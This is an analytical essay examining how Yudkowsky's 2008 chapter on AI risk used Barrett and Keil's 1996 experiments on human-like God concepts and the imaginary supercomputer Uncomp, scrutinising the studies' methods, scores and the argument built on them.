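# Experiments on human-like God concepts as evidence of bias in imagining AI

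## What did the 2008 chapter say the God experiments show about AI?

Anthropomorphism means expecting human properties in something that is not human. People anthropomorphize pets, storms, gods and computers, often without noticing. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, a 1996 study by Cornell psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, compared university students' professed concept of God (what they said God was like when asked directly) with their concept in use (the picture they relied on while following a story). The two often clashed. Students distorted the stories, without realizing it, to fit a human-like God that their own stated theology ruled out. Another group got the same stories with an imaginary supercomputer, Uncomp, in God's place.

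Twelve years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the study as evidence in his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. The book also has chapters on asteroid strikes, super-volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Two draft papers*, an email announcing the draft to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) called the chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", his name for the problem of building an AI with reliably good aims.

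Yudkowsky opens the chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The first reason he gives for this mistake is anthropomorphism, and the God study is the only experiment he cites as evidence for it.

### The passage, from evolution to mind design space

Yudkowsky starts with a hypothetical adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the members of a species. If the genes are independent, only one organism in 1,024 has all ten. A gene that depends on a second gene brings no real advantage unless the second is reliably present. He concludes that complicated machinery has to be universal in a species that reproduces sexually. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He applies this to the human mind as well, noting that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear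 and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

People have such similar minds that they can easily predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This worked for early humans because every powerful intelligence they met was another human. Yudkowsky worries that people keep using this method to predict things that are built completely differently.

Yudkowsky's first example of anthropomorphism comes from the film *The Matrix* (1999). Agent Smith, supposedly an artificial intelligence, is cool and expressionless at first. Later, while interrogating a human prisoner, he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it as a human's would. The second example is William Paley, an eighteenth-century theologian who concluded that the complex order of living things came from a designer. Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphism "flypaper for unwary scientists"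 and credits Darwin with escaping it.

Yudkowsky describes the experiments in a single paragraph. He says the subjects strongly professed that God could be in more than one place at a time and could attend to several events at once. Barrett and Keil gave them stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. The subjects then answered questions about the stories or retold them, and their responses suggested a God who was in one place at a time and did one thing after another. Yudkowsky says it was lucky for his purposes that the experiments also included a computer group. To give the computer, Uncomp, something like God's omnipresence, the experimenters told these subjects that its sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the earth. These subjects too, he reports, "exhibited strong anthropomorphism, though significantly less than the God group".

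He draws from this what he calls the key result, which is that people can be consciously convinced that a machine does not resemble a person and still "visualize scenarios" in which it does, though to a lesser degree than they do with God. The paragraph includes no figures, such as the number of subjects, their scores, or the size of the gap between God and Uncomp. "Visualize" is an interpretation, since Barrett and Keil had only subjects' answers and retellings.

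Yudkowsky's next example is the covers of old pulp science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would have no obvious reason to want a human woman. Yudkowsky doubts that any artist reasoned that all minds are wired roughly alike and that the monster would therefore find her attractive. He thinks the artist probably never considered the monster's mind and saw the woman's sexiness as a property of hers that didn't depend on who was looking. A footnote ties this to what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, the error of mistaking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the object. Yudkowsky adds that people can also start from a conclusion and look for a neutral-sounding argument that leads to it. If they first reached the conclusion by consulting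 their own human reactions, finding such an argument later doesn't change that.

The film and the magazine covers are weak evidence. A publisher who wanted to sell magazines to young men had a good reason to put a woman in a torn dress on the cover, regardless of what the staff believed about insects, and a film villain needs a face that an audience can read. Both examples illustrate the error without showing that anyone made it, so the claim that people do make it depends heavily on the God study.

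Yudkowsky advises readers to study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics. He says early biologists tried to predict natural selection by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes" and produced a great deal of nonsense, which the field began to clear out systematically only in the late 1960s. He later adds that many of them had expected natural selection to do all sorts of nice things, had thought up elaborate reasons why it would, and were disappointed. This is a better example than the monster because natural selection really does produce intricate designs without a human mind, and scientists made predictions about it that turned out to be wrong. It would be better still if the chapter described one of those predictions.

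The passage ends with mind design space, the imagined range of all possible minds. Evolution conserves old structures. Many of the genes that lay out an embryo's body plan are the same in humans and fruit flies, and the molecular machinery that cells use to make their fuel (ATP synthase) is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. AI designs have no such shared ancestry, so Yudkowsky writes that two of them might resemble each other less than the reader resembles a petunia. He asks the reader to picture a huge map with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life in a slightly larger circle around it, and every other possible mind in the rest. The map sits within a still larger space of "optimization processes", his term for anything that reliably steers towards a small set of outcomes among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection belongs in that larger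 space but off the map, because it has no mind. He concludes that the size of the space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky does not number his argument. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. People profess a God who is free of human limits.
2. When they follow stories about God, they process them as if God were human-like.
3. They do the same with stories about a computer.
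4. So a conscious belief that an AI is unlike a human does not stop people from picturing it as human-like.
5. So human assumptions contaminate people's forecasts of what an AI will want and do.
6. Such forecasts are illegitimate, because human minds fill only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

The first three steps describe the experiments, and anyone can check them against the 1996 paper. The fourth, the "key result", goes a little beyond the data even on a charitable reading, because Barrett and Keil also reported that they could change the degree of anthropomorphism by making subjects more aware of their own theological beliefs. Yudkowsky leaves this out. If reminding people of their beliefs changes the outcome, conscious belief has some influence, and the fourth step holds only as the weaker claim that belief does not reliably stop people from picturing an AI as human-like.

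The sixth step is a different kind of claim. It concerns which inferences are justified, so it doesn't depend on psychology. Even if nobody had ever anthropomorphized anything, a forecast that an arbitrary mind will be human-like could still be unsupported. People might also anthropomorphize constantly and turn out to be right about a particular machine. The God experiments therefore don't support the sixth step, and their failure wouldn't weaken it.

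The fifth step makes a study of students and God relevant to a book about catastrophes. Yudkowsky doesn't state it anywhere between the definition of anthropomorphism and the map of minds. He goes straight from how people "visualize scenarios" to the monster. Yet the examples on either side of the experiments all depend on this step. Agent Smith's disgust is an emotion, the monster's interest in the woman is a desire, and the early biologists were wrong about what evolution would do. But the experiments, as Yudkowsky describes them, concern where God is and how many things God can do at once. Someone reading at normal speed will probably fill in the step without noticing that Yudkowsky left it out.

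Yudkowsky comes closest to stating this on the following page, where he writes that anthropomorphism leads people to believe they can make predictions about a thing when all they know is that it is an "intelligence", because the brain automatically puts itself in the thing's place. He says this may have contributed to AI's embarrassing history of failed promises. He then warns that researchers might assemble a powerful AI out of parts that happen to work, without understanding the whole, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly. He says that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is survivable as long as the builders know that they don't know, but that mistakenly believing an AI will be friendly leads to catastrophe.

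But the mistaken belief in that story has at least two possible sources, and Yudkowsky does not separate them. One is anthropomorphism. The builders are decent people, so when they imagine themselves in the machine's position, they expect it to have decent intentions. The other is wishful thinking, which he brings up in the same pages when he compares some early AI researchers to alchemists. An alchemist can expect to turn lead into gold without attributing a human mind to the lead. If wishful thinking explains most of the builders' misplaced confidence, the God experiments have little bearing on it.

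A few pages later, Yudkowsky warns against asking what "AIs" will "want", as though all of them would want the same thing. He also criticizes people who jump from what a superintelligence could do to what it will do without asking about its motives. He then admits that treating "capability" and "motive" as separate parts of a mind is itself anthropomorphic, though useful. If he is right, some anthropomorphism is hard to avoid even for a writer who is on guard against it. That fits the fifth step, though it is only one case. It also suggests that the error comes in degrees, which the word "outlaws" in the sixth step does not allow for.

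### What the draft had and the book lost

An earlier version of the chapter did state the fifth step. The draft of 31 August 2006, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated before publication, has two passages that are not in the printed book. Both reappear, in nearly the same words, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), his reworking of the material for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

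The shorter passage, directly after the key result, calls anthropomorphic bias "insidious" because it happens without intent, without the person realizing it, and despite apparent knowledge. The last two reasons fit Barrett and Keil's findings fairly well. Their subjects were unaware of the distortion, and had described a God quite unlike the one in their retellings.

In the longer passage, which follows the bug-eyed monster example, Yudkowsky writes that human assumptions can slip into any stage of an argument about what another mind will do, because they are too familiar for people to notice. He imagines someone objecting to the magazine illustrator that a giant male bug would surely prefer giant female bugs. The illustrator replies that the alien may start out liking hard exoskeletons, but once it meets human women it will realize that their skin is much nicer, and with advanced enough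 technology it will re-engineer itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy at one remove, because the illustrator now gives the alien a human reason for acquiring a human desire instead of giving it the desire from the start. An alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no motive to change its taste unless it already has some human sense of what it would be better to find attractive. Yudkowsky warns that each extra step in a long argument is another chance to repeat the error.

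The illustrator in that exchange shows how a mistake like the one in the God study could survive careful thought. The study itself cannot show this, because Barrett and Keil's subjects were following stories and distorted them without noticing, whereas a person forecasting an AI's behaviour may have weeks to think and colleagues to point out mistakes. The conversation is invented, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does. It is at least an attempt to get from the fourth step to the fifth. The 2008 book keeps only the shorter warning about rationalization, which still begins "It is also a serious error", although the error that "also" originally referred to is gone.

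Yudkowsky is also more candid in the draft about the standing of the evidence. In the introduction he places AI at the frontier but calls cognitive biases "settled science", for which a writer need only quote the literature. That may explain why the God study gets one paragraph and no scrutiny. Both wordings are still in circulation because Yudkowsky's own web page for the chapter (2007) offers a draft for download rather than the printed text.

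The 2012 version keeps the paragraph on God and Uncomp almost word for word. It drops Paley, the petunia and the advice to study evolutionary biology, but still mentions the disappointed biologists later. It adds no newer research on anthropomorphism, though some existed. In the same volume, Yampolskiy and Fox, who also argue that most possible minds would be unlike human ones, list a 2007 psychological theory of when people see human qualities in things. The volume also includes a critical response to Yudkowsky's chapter by Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds and machine ethics. Allen compares the chapter's guidance to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, and complains that the chapter cites nothing more recent than 2004. He does not discuss the God study or anthropomorphism.

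Yudkowsky has since made the case without mentioning the experiments, God or Uncomp. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an undated web page that accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, again discusses *The Matrix*, the pulp covers and the habit of putting oneself in another mind's place. It also describes an opposite error, mechanomorphism, which is expecting a thing to behave like a simple machine when it does not. The page now makes the fifth step explicitly. It rejects the forecast that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work, because nobody may assume without further argument that an AI has human-like emotions.

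## What happened when people recalled stories about God?

The first two steps of the argument rest on how a few dozen university students responded to eight very short stories. Barrett and Keil also asked the students directly what God is like, but expected the answers to mislead. Someone who pictures God in human terms from day to day might not want to admit it to a psychologist, because it could sound "juvenile", and would fall back on abstract doctrine instead. In their 1996 paper, Barrett and Keil called this tendency to answer direct questions about God with approved doctrine "theological correctness". Barrett's *Theological Correctness* (1999) broadened the term to cover the situation in which one person holds several contradictory versions of the same concept.

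To get around this, Barrett and Keil adapted a method that the psychologists John Bransford and Nancy McCarrell had described in 1974. People hear a story too long to remember word for word, and the experimenter looks at what they add or change when they recall it. Listeners supply part of any story themselves, so their mistakes are a clue to what they supplied. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, a critical essay on the God experiments, gives two examples. People remember a story much better if they learn its title beforehand, but learning it afterwards doesn't help. And people who hear about a wedding in an unfamiliar culture tend to change it to be more like the weddings they know.

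### What a wrong "yes" means

Twenty-two students took part in Study 1A, the main experiment. They listened to a cassette of eight stories, each about 100 words long, with God as a character. After each story the experimenter asked who the main character was, whether the author was male or female, and whether the author was over or under thirty. Barrett and Keil included these questions only to create a delay, because in pilot work without one some people had remembered the exact words. The students then heard a recorded list of eight or nine statements, with a pause of about two seconds after each, and circled "yes" if they thought the statement had been in the story and "no" if not.

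Of the 66 statements, 44 were base items about the plain facts of the stories, and "yes" was the correct answer to 21 of these. The other 22 statements were God items, which added a human limit that the story had not mentioned, so the correct answer was always "no".

In one story, a boy is swimming alone in a fast, rocky river when his leg gets stuck between two rocks. He thinks he is going to drown, and he struggles and prays. At that moment "God was answering another prayer in another part of the world", but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. One base item was that the boy was swimming alone, which is true. One God item was "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy." The correct answer is "no", because the narrator never mentions the other prayer ending, and God could have freed the boy while still answering it. A student who circled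 "yes" had remembered something that wasn't in the story. Barrett and Keil took this as a sign that the student had pictured God answering the prayers one after the other, as a person would have to.

However, a wrong "yes" doesn't contradict anyone's theology, because an all-powerful God can answer prayers one at a time. Barrett and Keil accept this, but reply that being able to behave in some way is different from having behaved that way in the story. They are right about the scoring, since the student has misremembered the story whatever God is capable of. But the evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky (2006) suggests when he describes people anthropomorphizing "in the face of their deliberate beliefs". A student who fills a gap in the story with human-like behavior has shown a default assumption, and may not have contradicted any of their beliefs about God.

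The God items covered seven limits: moving about, being in a particular place, needing senses to learn things, doing one task at a time, having a single focus of attention, having senses that can fail, and being unable to tell competing sights or sounds apart. Some items depend on very small differences in wording, and Shtulman and Rattner (2018) explain two of these in *Theories of God*. In one story, a girl puts a fallen baby bird back in its nest, and God is aware of this and pleased by it. Many students accepted the statement that God was pleased by *seeing* it, which implies that God must perceive an event to know of it. In another, a woman lost in a cave wakes to find a way out and sees nobody there. Students accepted the statement that God "had already left", which implies that God was in a particular place and could leave it.

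The second of these seems like good evidence, because nobody says that a being who is everywhere "had already left". The first is more doubtful, because people often say "see" when they mean "know". The cave story also came with the statement that God heard the woman's prayer and helped her. The answer key marks "yes" as wrong, presumably because the narrator mentions only that God responded. But believers ordinarily say "God heard my prayer" to mean that God answered it, so a student could circle "yes" without imagining that God has anything like ears. Barrett and Keil printed the statements for only a few of the stories, so a reader can't tell how many of the 22 have this weakness. They themselves warn against drawing firm conclusions about any single property.

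Westh makes a different complaint, that only about half of the list is specific to beings with minds. A rock can also be in one place and move to another. So some of what the paper calls anthropomorphism may be the assumption that God is a thing with a location, not the assumption that God is a person.

### The scores

Eighteen of the 22 students also filled in a questionnaire about God. Seventeen of them (94.4%) agreed that God can read minds, and the same proportion agreed with each of the claims that God knows everything and can do several mental things at once. Everyone who answered the questions about sight and hearing said that God doesn't need to be near something to see or hear it, and 93.3% said the same about smell, taste and touch. When asked where God is, 75% chose "everywhere", 18.7% "nowhere" and 6.3% "many places at once", while nobody chose one place at a time.

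On the recall task, the students correctly answered 86.2% of the base items (about 38 of 44) but only 38.8% of the God items (eight or nine of 22). The average student therefore remembered 13 or 14 human limits that were never in the stories.

It is unclear which students these scores describe. Barrett and Keil say they analysed Study 1A using the eighteen students who did both tasks. For comparisons with the other experiments, they used the fifteen students who heard the stories before seeing the questionnaire, four of whom left without completing it. Only eleven students belong to both groups, yet Barrett and Keil report the same averages, 38.8% and 86.2%, for both. They probably used one group's averages for both groups. This seems unlikely to change the overall picture, given the size of the gap between the averages, but the scores may include a few people whose professed concept of God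 nobody recorded.

Some people have better memories than others, so to compare groups fairly, Barrett and Keil used adjusted accuracy, which is a person's accuracy on God items divided by their accuracy on base items. A student who got 33 of the 44 base items right (75%) and 11 of the 22 God items right (50%) would have an adjusted accuracy of 50 ÷ 75, or about 67%. A score of 100% would mean that the student did as well on the God items as on the base items. Dividing the group's average accuracies (38.8 ÷ 86.2) gives 45.0%. Barrett and Keil reported 45.1% because they calculated each student's ratio first and then averaged the ratios.

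Subtracting this number from 100 gives 54.9%, which is the students' shortfall on the God items relative to their ordinary memory. Westh takes this as the share of all instances in which the students used a human-like God. The students gave the wrong answer to 61.2% of the God items, and how they pictured God has to be inferred from those answers.

Barrett and Keil thought that the God items being harder might explain some of the gap, but not most of it. If the God items were just more difficult questions of the same sort, they argued, students who did well on the base items should also have done well on the God items. The correlation between the two scores was only .092, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only eighteen people, though, a measured correlation of .092 is compatible with a true correlation from about –.4 to about +.5, so the study could easily have missed a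 moderately strong relation.

Barrett and Keil also checked whether the students might have been guessing. If the students had no usable concept of God, or if the stories were too ambiguous, they should have been right about half the time. Barrett and Keil calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably consistent with the observed scores. Its upper end was 47.9%, so they concluded that the students had done significantly worse than chance, which means that something was pulling the students towards the wrong answer. (A rough check, using the reported standard deviation of 14.9 points for this group and a sample of fifteen, puts the upper end at about 47%, which leads to the same conclusion.)

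Barrett and Keil call the 50% benchmark "extremely conservative". I think that is too generous, because the correct answer on their test is always "no". Anyone who tends to say "yes" when unsure will score below 50%, even with no concept of God.

### Did the students just tend to say "yes"?

We can partly answer this from the base items, although Barrett and Keil don't do the calculation. The students weren't saying "yes" to everything. "No" was the correct answer to 23 of the 44 base items, and the students got 13.8% of the base items wrong, or about six each. Even if all six mistakes were wrong "yes" answers, the students would have said "yes" to only about 26% of the false base items, compared with 61% of the God items.

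Students might still have said "yes" when a statement sounded close enough to what they had heard, since they had only two seconds to answer. Many of the false base items were easy to reject. After the story about the bird, for example, students had to decide whether the girl was playing in a jungle, when she had been in a forest of birches and oaks. The God items usually sounded much more like the stories.

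Study 3 did not use the statements. Thirteen new people read four of the eight stories on paper and rewrote each one in their own words, with no time limit. Barrett and Keil told them they could add or leave out details as long as they kept the original meaning and made it clear. Because participants had no statements to agree with, any human limit in a retelling had to come from the writer or the story.

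Two scorers then checked the retellings for three things: additions that implied a human-like God, additions that made clear God was not human-like, and other factual errors. They agreed 94.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 52 retellings, 26 added human limits. Two, both from the same person, added details that made God less human, and four had other factual errors. Twelve of the thirteen people added a human limit at least once.

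In one story, God is listening to two birds beside an airport when a jet lands, so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. God listens to the jet until its engines stop. In one retelling, "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". In a story about a chef in Asia, a sewer line breaks and the chef can no longer smell the dinner. One person wrote that God and the chef were both dismayed, and that the smell was so bad that neither could enjoy the meal. Another person turned God into a homeless man in one story, the president of a large company in another, and "an unthinkable force" in a third.

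I find these retellings more convincing than the recall scores. Nothing in the jet story suggests that God has trouble hearing. The birds can't hear each other, and readers apply the same problem to God. A God who has trouble hearing also conflicts much more clearly with the idea of an unlimited God than one who answers two prayers in turn. The retellers had the page in front of them and no time limit, so neither bad memory nor having only two seconds to think can explain the change. Westh makes the same point about time against Barrett's 1999 article, which claims that people switch to a simple, intuitive concept when a task demands quick inferences.

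Barrett and Keil call the study preliminary. The scorers were familiar with the idea they were scoring for, and thirteen people is a small sample. Most of the retellings stayed very close to the originals, and the 26 is the number of retellings with at least one addition, not a measure of how human-like God was in each. One of the published examples isn't really a retelling, because the person wrote that the story about the drowning boy "suggests" God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time but gets to each of them eventually, much as Santa Claus gets to every house in one night. Westh thinks this reader was trying to work out what the writer of the story meant. If so, the human limit may have come from the story's wording rather than the reader's own idea of God. Study 3 rules out a habit of saying "yes", but it can't rule this out, because the retellers read the same stories.

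### Who the subjects were

Yudkowsky's summary combines these experiments, implying that "the same subjects" who "strongly professed belief" in an unlimited God then did the story tasks. That is correct for the eighteen students who did both the questionnaire and the recall task, but not for the retellers, who were thirteen different people. Barrett and Keil report no questionnaire for them, so Study 3 doesn't show that anyone's retelling conflicted with that person's own stated concept of God. One has to assume that the thirteen would have answered more or less as the eighteen did, which seems fair given that the questionnaire answers were nearly unanimous.

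The term "professed belief" is a bigger problem. The students in Study 1A came from a pool of 52 volunteers, aged 17 to 28, whom Barrett and Keil divided at random between this experiment, the one with the computer Uncomp, and one in which students thought about theology first. The volunteers included Bahais, Buddhists, Catholics, Protestants, Hindus and Jews, and many said they were atheists or agnostics. The students were asked to answer from their own concept of God *assuming that God exists*, so an atheist who ticked "everywhere" was describing God as one might describe Sherlock Holmes, without professing a belief.

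Others have made the same mistake. Philosophy Talk's undated blog post *Theological Correctness Part I* presents the experiment as showing how members of religions process stories about the God they worship, and doesn't mention the atheists and agnostics. Shtulman and Rattner write that all the participants claimed God was omniscient and omnipresent, which slightly overstates the 94.4% figure and greatly overstates the 75% who chose "everywhere".

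This matters a lot for a claim about religion, where most of the interest is in the tension between what believers recite and how they think, but I think it matters less for Yudkowsky's purposes. He needs people who can describe a being correctly when asked but picture it incorrectly while following a story, whether or not they believe it exists. Most people who think about a future superintelligence are in a similar position to the atheists, since they are describing something they have never met and that may never exist.

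Atheists also seem to have quite definite ideas of God. Shtulman and Rattner asked 275 undergraduates, 42% of whom said God does not exist, whether God has each of twelve human properties, such as dreaming, talking, sleeping or getting wet. The atheists said yes to 2.8 of them on average, and the theists to 4.6. Barrett and Keil noticed no obvious difference between theists and nontheists in their experiments, but they tested so few people that only a large difference would have shown up.

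### Thinking about theology first

Barrett and Keil originally planned for half the students in Study 1A to fill in the questionnaire before hearing the stories and half afterwards. After fourteen students, seven in each order, they noticed that those who had started with the questionnaire seemed to do better on the God items. They then gave all the remaining students the stories first.

Study 1C tested this effect by having fifteen students from the same pool spend ten minutes writing answers to five questions about God before they heard the stories. The questions included whether God can be in two places at the same time, whether God can act on things without being near them, and whether God needs senses to gather information. The students then did the same recall task and got 47.3% of the God items right, against 38.8% for the students who had gone straight to the stories. They did better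 on fifteen of the 22 God items, worse on five and the same on two. The difference was statistically significant. The two groups did not differ on the base items, so the writing hadn't simply made the students more attentive.

The improvement was about two more correct answers out of 22, and the students were still wrong more often than right. Their scores were also more spread out than in Study 1A, and Barrett and Keil quote three students to show why. One wrote a thoughtful answer about whether an all-seeing God can choose not to see something, and got 90.9% of the God items right. Another, who had never given these questions much thought, got 54.5%. A third wrote only "See above question/answer", and got 27.3%. Shtulman and Rattner give 27% and 91% as the range of scores among Barrett and Keil's participants, but Barrett and Keil offer these figures only as illustrations, and all three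 students were in Study 1C.

Barrett and Keil take Study 1C as strong evidence that the recall task measures the students' own concept of God. If students' ideas about God had no effect on how they followed the stories, reminding them of those ideas should have made no difference. I'm less sure, because the five questions were also a fairly good hint. One asked whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at once. In one of the stories that followed, God is helping an angel with a crossword puzzle when a woman lost in a forest begins to pray. A student who had just spent ten minutes on that question might well be alert to the same issue in the story. Westh similarly suggests that students may have been trying, perhaps without realizing it, to work out what the task was for.

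### Two concepts of God, or one?

Barrett and Keil offer two interpretations of these results. They prefer the first, which is that people have at least two God concepts and use them in different settings. People use a theological concept to answer questions about doctrine and a human-like one to follow stories, and the two may be "fundamentally incompatible". The second interpretation is that some people may have only the human-like concept, plus a vocabulary they have learned for formal occasions. On this view the theological concept is "hollow", meaning that people can say God is everywhere but can't use the idea in their thinking.

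Study 1C counts somewhat against the harsher reading, since it isn't obvious why ten minutes with an empty vocabulary should improve anybody's memory for stories. If the questions worked as a hint, though, it counts for less. Philosophy Talk's blogger objects to a cruder version of the same idea, that believers are only pretending. The blogger grew up reciting the Apostles' Creed in church every Sunday and remembers people meaning it. I believe that, but sincerity doesn't settle the question, because it is possible to be entirely sincere about a sentence that one can't use to work anything out. (Many people are sincere in this way about E = mc².)

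Shtulman and Rattner raise another possibility at the end of *Theories of God*. Direct questions about God may bring out what a person endorses, while subtler tests such as story recall may bring out everything the person knows about God, endorsed or not. Everyone who grew up around Christianity has come across the image of God as an old man with a beard looking down from the clouds, including people who think the image is silly and people who think there is no God. If stories call up that image, it would explain why believers and nonbelievers looked so similar in Barrett and Keil's experiments.

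Yudkowsky's "key result" fits best with the view that people have two concepts of God, because it requires a real conscious belief that fails to control what a person pictures. If people have only learned to repeat the theological concept, they have no working belief to override. The equivalent for AI would be someone who has learned to say "it won't be like a human" without having any other idea of what it would be like. That could be just as dangerous, but arguing with the person's beliefs wouldn't help much. If the stories mainly called up a familiar image of God, the result might not apply to AI at all unless people have a similar stock image of a thinking machine. One way to test for this is to use a character nobody has heard of, as Barrett and Keil did with Uncomp.

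## Did people treat an imaginary supercomputer as they treated God?

In Study 1B, fifteen students from the same pool as the God group heard the eight stories with a computer in God's place. Barrett and Keil ran it at the same time as the God experiment but didn't tell the computer group that the research was about God.

The experimenter first read a description of Uncomp aloud twice. In the description, the year is 4093, and the United Nations has built Uncomp, a supercomputer, to help keep peace and do good in the world. Uncomp consists of pairs of microscopic disks, which cover every square centimetre of the earth and never move. One disk in each pair is a sensor. The sensors give Uncomp something like sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch without direct contact. They also pick up heat, chemical activity and the electrical activity of brains, so Uncomp can read minds. The other disk is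 an effector, which can move objects without touching them and change how people think and feel. Uncomp has no central processor, isn't anywhere in particular, and does many things in many places at once. It also has a program for ethics and a program for emotions.

The students then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz on the description. Fourteen got everything right, and the fifteenth made one mistake, which the experimenter corrected. After the quiz, the students did the same recall task as the God group, with almost the same stories. People in trouble called to Uncomp instead of praying, and Uncomp did a crossword puzzle with a United Nations delegate instead of an angel.

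### Why a study of God included a computer

Barrett and Keil included Uncomp to check their method, not to study AI. They worried that their stories might make any character seem human. A phrase such as "God watched" could lead listeners to set aside their own idea of God and adopt one that suited the story, and then their mistakes would not be evidence of how they thought of God. Nobody had heard of Uncomp before, so if the wording alone caused the mistakes, students should make as many about Uncomp as about God. Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, still describes the tests with novel characters as "control experiments", and cites them as evidence that the stories don't necessarily imply the human limits that people remember.

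| | God group | Uncomp group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on God or Uncomp items | 38.8% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy on base items | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 45.1% | 59.9% |

The Uncomp group did better, as Barrett and Keil had predicted, but not by much. The 10.3-point difference in the first row is about two statements out of twenty. The difference in adjusted accuracy is larger partly because the adjustment divides by base accuracy, and the Uncomp group remembered the plain facts slightly less well. With the God group's base accuracy, the Uncomp group's adjusted score would have been about 57%.

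The first row also compares slightly different tests. Barrett and Keil dropped two items about location when they scored the Uncomp group, because the students had been told that Uncomp was everywhere, so "no" was no longer clearly correct. They seem to have kept both items for the God group, whose average is the same 38.8% as before. If everyone in the God group got those two items wrong, their average on the other twenty would be 42.7%, and the gap would shrink to 6.4 points. If everyone got them right, the gap would grow to 16.4. Comparing the twenty shared items one at a time avoids this problem. The Uncomp group did better on fifteen, worse on four and the same on one.

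Barrett and Keil tested the difference in adjusted accuracy with a simple method that suits small groups. They added the number of Uncomp students who scored higher than everyone in the God group to the number of God students who scored lower than everyone in the Uncomp group. The total was seven, about the smallest that is significant at the usual 5% level. The other 23 students' scores overlapped. Yudkowsky is therefore right, in his chapter in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume, that the Uncomp group anthropomorphized "significantly less than the God group", but the difference was only narrowly significant.

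The difference may also not be due to computers. The Uncomp students had just heard the relevant properties twice and answered questions about them, while most of the God group went straight to the stories. The students who thought about theology first did almost as well as the Uncomp group, and Westh suspects that the same process affected both groups.

### Three explanations for the mistakes about Uncomp

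The average student still accepted about ten of the twenty false statements about Uncomp. Some remembered it moving, even though the description ruled this out and they had just answered a quiz question on this point correctly. This is a more direct contradiction than most of the mistakes about God. Barrett and Keil call the results "curious" and suggest three explanations.

One explanation is that the students' idea of Uncomp changed during the experiment. Uncomp was new to them, so their picture of it may have been unstable, and each story and suggestive statement could have made it a little more human-like. Barrett and Keil say they can't tell from their data whether this happened. Comparing the early stories with the later ones would have been a start, but everyone heard them in the same order, so the later ones might just have been harder. This explanation would weaken Yudkowsky's argument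 most, since the human-like picture would come from the experiment and not from a habit the students brought with them.

Barrett and Keil think it more likely that Uncomp was too new and complicated for students to keep in mind while they followed a story, so they imagined a human-like character instead, which was easier. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea. But in this explanation the mistake depends on unfamiliarity, and these students had known about Uncomp for only a few minutes. Someone who has spent years working on a machine might not make the same mistake.

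The last possibility is that students found the description hard to digest because Uncomp is a physical thing with parts and mechanisms. Barrett and Keil suggest that people might have managed without a human-like picture if Uncomp had been free of all that. This would suit Yudkowsky, since any AI is a physical thing too. It fits awkwardly with the main result, though, because God has no parts or mechanisms in most theology, and students gave God more human limits than they gave Uncomp. (Barrett and Keil could reply that the students already had a human-like God in their heads.)

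They trace all three explanations to the fact that Uncomp belongs to the natural world and God does not, so they warn that Uncomp "cannot be a proper substitute for God". They conclude only that human-like concepts play a larger role in stories about God than in stories about Uncomp, and that the wording of the stories can't account for all of the mistakes about God.

Yudkowsky isn't using Uncomp to learn about God, so that warning doesn't count directly against him. His problem is that nobody in Study 1 heard the stories with an ordinary computer as the main character. A student in the mid-1990s might have pictured Uncomp as an enormous desktop machine that sits in one place and works through its jobs in order. That student would agree that Uncomp "had just finished" with one call when it answered the next, and Barrett and Keil would score the answer as anthropomorphism when it was really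 the opposite error, mechanomorphism. The mistakes about movement are harder to explain this way, since desktop computers don't move around, but Barrett and Keil don't report how many students made them.

### Was it "strong anthropomorphism"?

Barrett and Keil write only that subjects anthropomorphized Uncomp. Yudkowsky added the word "strong", and whether it is fair depends on what one compares the 49.1% with.

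The result looks strong compared with the 81.5% that the same students scored on base items. They had shown on the quiz that they understood Uncomp, and they remembered most of the stories' facts, yet they were wrong about half of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits. Barrett and Keil make this comparison themselves. It assumes that the Uncomp items would have been about as easy as the base items for someone who understood Uncomp correctly. That is doubtful, because some items became worse tests when the name changed to Uncomp. Uncomp has sensors that work roughly like eyes, so a student who agreed that it was pleased by *seeing* the girl rescue the baby bird has added a detail to the story but has hardly treated Uncomp as a person.

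The God group scored below 50%, the score expected by chance, but the Uncomp group's average was not clearly below it. Barrett and Keil don't compare the Uncomp scores with chance or report how spread out they were. If the spread was similar to the God group's, the true Uncomp average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 41% to 57%, so the students' answers can't be distinguished from guessing. Guessing would fit Barrett and Keil's own suggestion that the concept was too complicated to use, except that the students would have been confused rather than replacing Uncomp with a human-like character.

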